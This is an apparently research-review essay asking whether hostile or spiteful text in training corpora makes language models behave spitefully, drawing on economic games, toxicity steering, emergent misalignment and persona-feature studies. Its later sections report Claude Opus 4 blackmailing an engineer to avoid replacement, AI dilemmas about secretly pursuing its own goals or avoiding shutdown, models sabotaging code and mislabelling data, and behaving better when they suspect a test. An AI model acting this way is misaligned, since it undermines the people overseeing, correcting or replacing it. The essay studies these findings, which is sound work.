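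Taking money benefits the taker, so none of this is spite. Still, if GPT-4 had simply copied the amount of theft and cruelty in the news, we would expect it to be too pessimistic about people, and it was too optimistic. The error was no smaller for experiments published before 2021, which GPT-4 could have read about in training. Capraro and colleagues suggest that the training text may be biased towards a rosy view of people, or that post-training may have made the model too positive. Either could lead a model to underestimate money burning as well, but that is a guess from a different game and an old model. (Several newer models also gave more than people do when they played the game themselves, according to *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), but a model's own choice isn't a prediction about people.)

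A result that looks much more impressive comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters. A later version of the paper points out that many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation can't explain all of this.

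An effect is a difference between two conditions, so a model can predict it correctly while getting both rates wrong. In the Slovak experiment on nastiness in groups, 4% of students harmed a stranger when deciding alone, and 13% did when a group hid their choices. A model that predicted 24% and 33% would get the difference of nine percentage points exactly right, but its estimate for students deciding alone would be six times too high. Similarly, GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give in dictator games if they could also take, but it overestimated giving both with and without that option.

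Post-training makes it harder to tell what a model learned from its corpus. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses by 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. They measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' responses, using essentially the same loss that models minimise in training. Base models, which have had no post-training, predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions), but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

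Binz and colleagues group their results by broad domain, so they don't show whether post-training makes models worse at predicting spite specifically. Still, their finding means we can infer little about a chatbot's corpus from its optimistic view of human nature. Post-training doesn't have to make models worse at predicting behaviour. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual participants' responses, which improved the models' predictions even for studies left out of the training data.

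A model may also fail to distinguish spite from an ordinary act when the descriptions differ by only a few words. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but four models rated the two about equally. A similarly small change separates "He cut down her tree because it was diseased" from "He cut down her tree because she loved it."

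### Knowing the rate and continuing the story

A model can have accurate information about how rare an act is and still write a story in which the act is common. Its training rewards it for predicting each text as written, and many texts don't reflect real frequencies.

*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) explains that a base model learns from billions of snippets, each with a context that the model can't see. It has to infer from the words whether it is reading a diary, a court report or a thriller. If $c$ stands for the kind of text, the probability that the next event is spiteful is

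$$P(\text{spite}) = \sum_c P(c) \times P(\text{spite} \mid c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is how likely each kind of text is, given the words so far. Take an invented corpus with many passages in which someone is alone in a neighbour's garden. Nine tenths are from diaries, where 1% of the visitors damage something, which is also the real rate. The rest are from thrillers, where 60% do. If nothing indicates the kind of text, the best prediction is

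$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 6.9\%$$

Once the text is clearly a thriller, the best prediction is 60%. A model that "corrected" this to the true rate of 1% would do worse in training, with an average loss of 2.77 on this prediction instead of 0.67. Training therefore pushes a model to reproduce the exaggeration in thrillers, and to give the real rate only where the text reflects it. The same model could correctly answer "one" if asked how many visitors in 100 damage a neighbour's garden.

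This changes how we should read the early results. The prompt "The person is ___" gives little indication of what kind of text it comes from, so a model's answer reflects a mixture that includes obituaries and crime news. BERT's answer, "killed", is therefore weak evidence that BERT misrepresented how people spend their time. By contrast, "It is known that most bananas have the color" calls for a fact, and the largest models mostly supplied one.

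The way a program chooses words from the model's probabilities also affects how often spite appears. If it picks continuations in proportion to their probability, about 7 in 100 unlabelled garden stories and 60 in 100 thrillers will turn spiteful. If it always picks the most probable continuation, none of the unlabelled stories will turn spiteful, but all of the thrillers will. The same model can therefore seem to remove the spite in its training text or to exaggerate it.

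Researchers who use a model to simulate a population can supply some of the missing context themselves. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) told models how much the player they were simulating cared about others, varying this in the proportions found among real people. This brought the simulated choices closer to human ones in a game where players decide at each step whether to stop, but many models were still further from human behaviour than a program that chose at random.

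Researchers could use the Czech money-burning game, in which 8.6% of students burned a stranger's money, to compare the rate of spite a model states with the rate it produces when continuing text. They would ask a base model and its post-trained version what percentage of students burned money, then have each continue transcripts of the experiment and, finally, short stories that begin with the same choice. If a model answered near 8.6% but produced far more burning in the stories, that would mean it could state the right rate and was copying fiction when it wrote the stories. If its answer were also far too high, overreporting of spite in the training text might have distorted its information about people too. The Czech paper may be in the models' training text, so a new experiment with unpublished results would be a fairer test.

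## Does hostile text make a model behave spitefully?

Training models on different text and comparing their behaviour is the most direct way to find out whether hostile text affects how a model acts as an assistant when nobody has asked it to play a villain.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with text about AI systems. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same kind of text after a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the main training data. The other two learned from ordinary text mixed with about 1% model-written documents, such as news articles and film summaries, which showed AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

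The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it pursue either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. About two thirds of the dilemmas resembled situations in the added documents.

| Training text | Bad option, dilemmas like those in the added documents | Bad option, other dilemmas |
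|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect, and only on dilemmas like those they described. The model trained on them may have learned what AI systems do in particular situations rather than a general disposition to behave badly. It chose the bad option 51% of the time, but guessing would give 50%, so this doesn't necessarily mean that it favoured bad behaviour. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to unfamiliar dilemmas.

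Removing text about AI helped too, but the blocklist removed neutral discussion along with stories of evil machines, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the loss of hostile text. Tice and colleagues were able to train each version only once, and they note that choosing between two written options is a simplistic test.

None of this measures spite. The researchers designed the bad options to be useful to an AI, for example by helping it avoid shutdown or gain resources, so choosing them wouldn't count as spite under the economists' test. The added documents were also about AI systems, and a model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" would probably draw on them more readily than on a forum post by a man who let down his neighbour's tyres.

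### Why more toxic text can make toxicity easier to remove

After all four models went through the same post-training, the one trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI chose the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Then they had the models continue prompts from two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and used Perspective to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

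The table gives the ToxiGen scores. In steering, researchers add numbers to a model's internal activity as it writes, here to make its output less toxic. In preference training, they show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one.

| Treatment | Trained without 4chan | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
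| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model before any treatment, as expected from the imitation argument, but it was the less toxic of the two after each treatment.

Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, but a model has more concepts than it has room for separate directions, so some overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, the entanglement of that concept is its greatest overlap with any other:

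$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A direction's overlap is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps with religion by 0.8, pushing a model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from religion, which makes it worse at a harmless subject. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push moves it only 2 units away from religion. A model that reads more toxic text may learn to separate toxicity from other subjects, which would let developers suppress it with less damage.

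In a tiny purpose-built model, a rare pattern became less entangled with others as the researchers added more examples of it. The evidence for the larger models is less direct. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan text than from that of a model trained with none.

The comparison in the table also slightly favours the 4chan model. Strong steering made that model much worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, while the other model's loss rose only from 2.60 to 2.88. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives a fairer comparison, because its loss is then 2.85, close to the other model's. At that setting, the 4chan model still scores far lower on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly higher on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

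Under steering, the benefit was greatest at 10% hostile text and shrank beyond that. Real corpora may contain much less. Mendu and colleagues found that 0.2% of Common Crawl pages promoted hate or violence, and Li and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 5%. Li and colleagues measured toxicity, so we don't know whether adding politely worded malice to the training text would make that kind of malice easier to remove.

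Still, the result weakens the case for filtering out as much hostile text as possible. Longpre and his co-authors had already found a trade-off when they compared 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, for *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. According to Li and colleagues, filtering out toxic text made those models worse at recognising toxicity and, in most subject areas, at answering questions.

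### Villains inside the model

Other researchers start with a finished model and look inside it for traces of hostile characters. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on examples of insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect at OpenAI by training a model on bad advice about a single subject. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

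To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then turned them up or down to see which affected behaviour. The feature they call "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. In a collection of web text, the passages that activated it were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the badly trained models suppressed their misbehaviour.

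Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its corpus, including bad ones. If it is then trained to give bad car advice, it can easily learn to do so by strengthening a character who would give such advice, but that character also does other bad things. Their work is the best evidence so far that villains' lines in training text can affect an assistant.

However, GPT-4o had learned the toxic character long before the bad training and did not normally behave like it. The change was also easy to reverse, since 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment caused by the insecure code. The ten most influential features also responded to more than hostility. Several responded to sarcasm and others to fiction or scathing reviews, and a writer can be sarcastic or scathing without wishing anyone harm.

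The search also finds text that activates a feature, which may not be the text that created it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) went further in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified similar features in four open models, searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and trained models on the text they found. Many of the documents were about villains, manipulation and domination, and they often came from opinion blogs or fan sites. Some were first-person accounts of abuse, so a filter based on these features could also remove victims' stories.

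The researchers then used documents they had found this way to fine-tune three of the models. In one version they tidied up the human-written text but kept its content and tone. In another, a language model used each document as inspiration for a new question and answer. These are the results for Google's Gemma 3, each with 1,000 examples and the same training settings:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
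|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, tidied up | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written answers based on such documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

A model trained on model-written answers based on random documents gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, so the villainous content mattered. But the human-written text mostly made the model incoherent. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned even after training on harmless human-written data.

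The weak result for human-written text is somewhat reassuring, but it may be partly due to the format. A web page is a strange answer to a user's question, and learning to give such answers could break a model's ability to converse before it changed the model's character. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect a character the model already knows to the role of assistant, and that model-written answers do this more efficiently. The result also comes from training on a thousand documents at the end of training, so we can't infer from it what millions do at the beginning.

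*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers evidence for a rival explanation, that bad training breaks down the assistant character instead of replacing it with a villain. Models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard who believes that only suffering controls people. The characters scored low on care and fairness, but none matched the moral profile of models trained on insecure code. Eight characters are a small sample, though, and a different character might have matched.

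*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and others, 2025) also finds directions for character traits, without using a sparse autoencoder. But a model that can recognise cruelty must represent it somehow, so finding a direction for it is weak evidence of how much cruelty was in the corpus or whether the model will act cruelly.

### Did stories about evil AI cause blackmail?

In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. The model learned that another system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair (Fortune, 2025). It often threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the replacement, and in some versions of the test it did so up to 96% of the time.

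In a May 2026 post on X quoted by Dataconomy, Anthropic blamed the behaviour on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. The Next Web (2026) called this, on one reading, the simplest possible explanation, since the test resembled stories about cornered machines and the model acted as the machines in those stories do.

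The evidence is in *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) published the same day. They consider whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether safety training had left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its corpus. They favour the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test it acted on its own with tools such as email.

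Three results support them. First, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, reports that a scaled-down version of the post-training slightly reduced misbehaviour in a smaller model, which suggests that the post-training was not the source. Second, in a related test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Third, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

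These results make it plausible that the behaviour came from the original corpus, but they don't establish which text was responsible. The name test shows that the effect of safety training depended partly on the name "Claude", but not where the model learned how other AI systems behave. And stories about good AI might reduce blackmail even if the model had never read about bad AI.

Another of their results further weakens the third argument. They trained Claude on three million tokens of chats in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22% to about 3% or less. If the success of training on good stories is evidence that bad stories caused the misbehaviour, then this result should equally be evidence that bad advice caused it.

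Kutasov and colleagues write in their technical post that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), omits that qualification.

Other kinds of text could explain the blackmail equally well. Novels and court reports contain plenty of people who discover an affair and use it as leverage, and the model could have learned from them without reading about a single robot. The model may also have worked out that blackmail would achieve the goal it had been given. In one example in the post, it reasons that it must serve American interests and that it can't do so after being shut down. (A model's stated reasoning may not be what drives its choice.)

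The test's design probably contributed too. Fortune reports that the scenario left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, so the 96% rate is weak evidence of how often it would choose blackmail if it had a good alternative. *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's original report on these tests, says the company had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

In the original report, the model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. We might expect the opposite if it were simply continuing a dramatic story. But it may have learned to behave well whenever it suspects a test, so this is weak evidence against Anthropic's explanation.

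The closest thing to a direct test is the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which removing most text about AI from the training data led models to make bad choices less often. That somewhat supports Anthropic, though the models were small and only had to pick between written options. A better test would train the same model with and without stories about evil AI, keeping neutral text about AI in both corpora, and then give both versions the blackmail scenario.

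Anthropic says that none of its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the test, which makes their scores less impressive, but later models had not. Frontier models from several developers still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. The coaching of whistleblowers is harder to trace to stories about evil machines.

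The blackmail wasn't spite, because the model stood to gain by it. The scenario would test for spite or vengefulness if the engineer had already made the replacement irreversible, because revealing his affair would then achieve nothing except to hurt him. A model that still revealed it would be behaving much more like the punishers in Zurich who took money from people who would never find out.

### Punishment without an innocent victim

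Economic games remove some of these complications, because the experimenter controls what each choice costs and achieves. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play six games, including a one-round common-pool game and two games in which a model could pay to punish another player. Each model played each game 100 times. The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models in the table are o1, Flash-Thinking and R1.

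| Model | Contributed to the common pool | Punished a player who had wronged it | Punished a player who had wronged someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 2% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 79% | 100% |

GPT-4o almost always punished on a stranger's behalf but seldom on its own behalf, which looks like the opposite of an avenger. DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret, because it never contributed to the common pool but usually punished others for failing to cooperate. That might seem spiteful or hypocritical in a person, but a model may be responding to each game separately, for example by treating one as a problem about maximising income and another as a question about fairness.

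Reasoning reduced contributions in all the model families tested, but had no consistent effect on punishment. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 stopped paying to help others or to enforce norms, but did not become more aggressive towards them. This behaviour is closer to selfishness than to spite. All these models are now old.

The punishment games always gave the model a wrongdoer to punish, so they can't distinguish a taste for justice from a taste for harm. For that, a model would need the chance to burn an innocent player's money, or to punish someone who had contributed generously. It would also need to play many times. In the Czech experiment, 1.7% of students burned money whatever the other person had done. If a model did so in 1.7% of games, there would be an 18% chance of seeing no burning at all in 100 games:

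$$(1 - 0.017)^{100} \approx 0.18$$

A thousand games would almost certainly reveal it.

### A kind model can come from a hostile corpus

A model might never burn anyone's money even if it learned from a very hostile corpus. Post-trained models are more generous than people in one of the most common games, which involves dividing money with a stranger. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters play this game. It gave away 46.4% on average, whereas people give about 28%. If we judged its corpus by this result, we would conclude that the people who wrote it were more generous than people really are.

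When Zhang and colleagues changed one word of the same model's instructions, from "generous" to "selfish", the share it gave fell from 49.1% to 22.1%. They also changed its behaviour by steering its internal activity while keeping the instructions the same. In a game where players decide how much money to entrust to someone else, the model normally invested 16.4% of what it had. Steering raised this to 43.2% or lowered it to 2.8%. The corpus was the same each time, so the model must have learned enough from it to behave in all these ways. How it usually behaves depends on post-training and the prompt.

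We should be able to learn more about training text from base models, because no one has yet trained them to be pleasant. But their behaviour depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles, so even their choices in a money-burning game would not directly measure the spite in their training text.

Post-training can also make the more hostile of two models the less hostile one, as preference training did in the 4chan experiment. Someone who tested only the finished models would probably misidentify which one was trained on 4chan.
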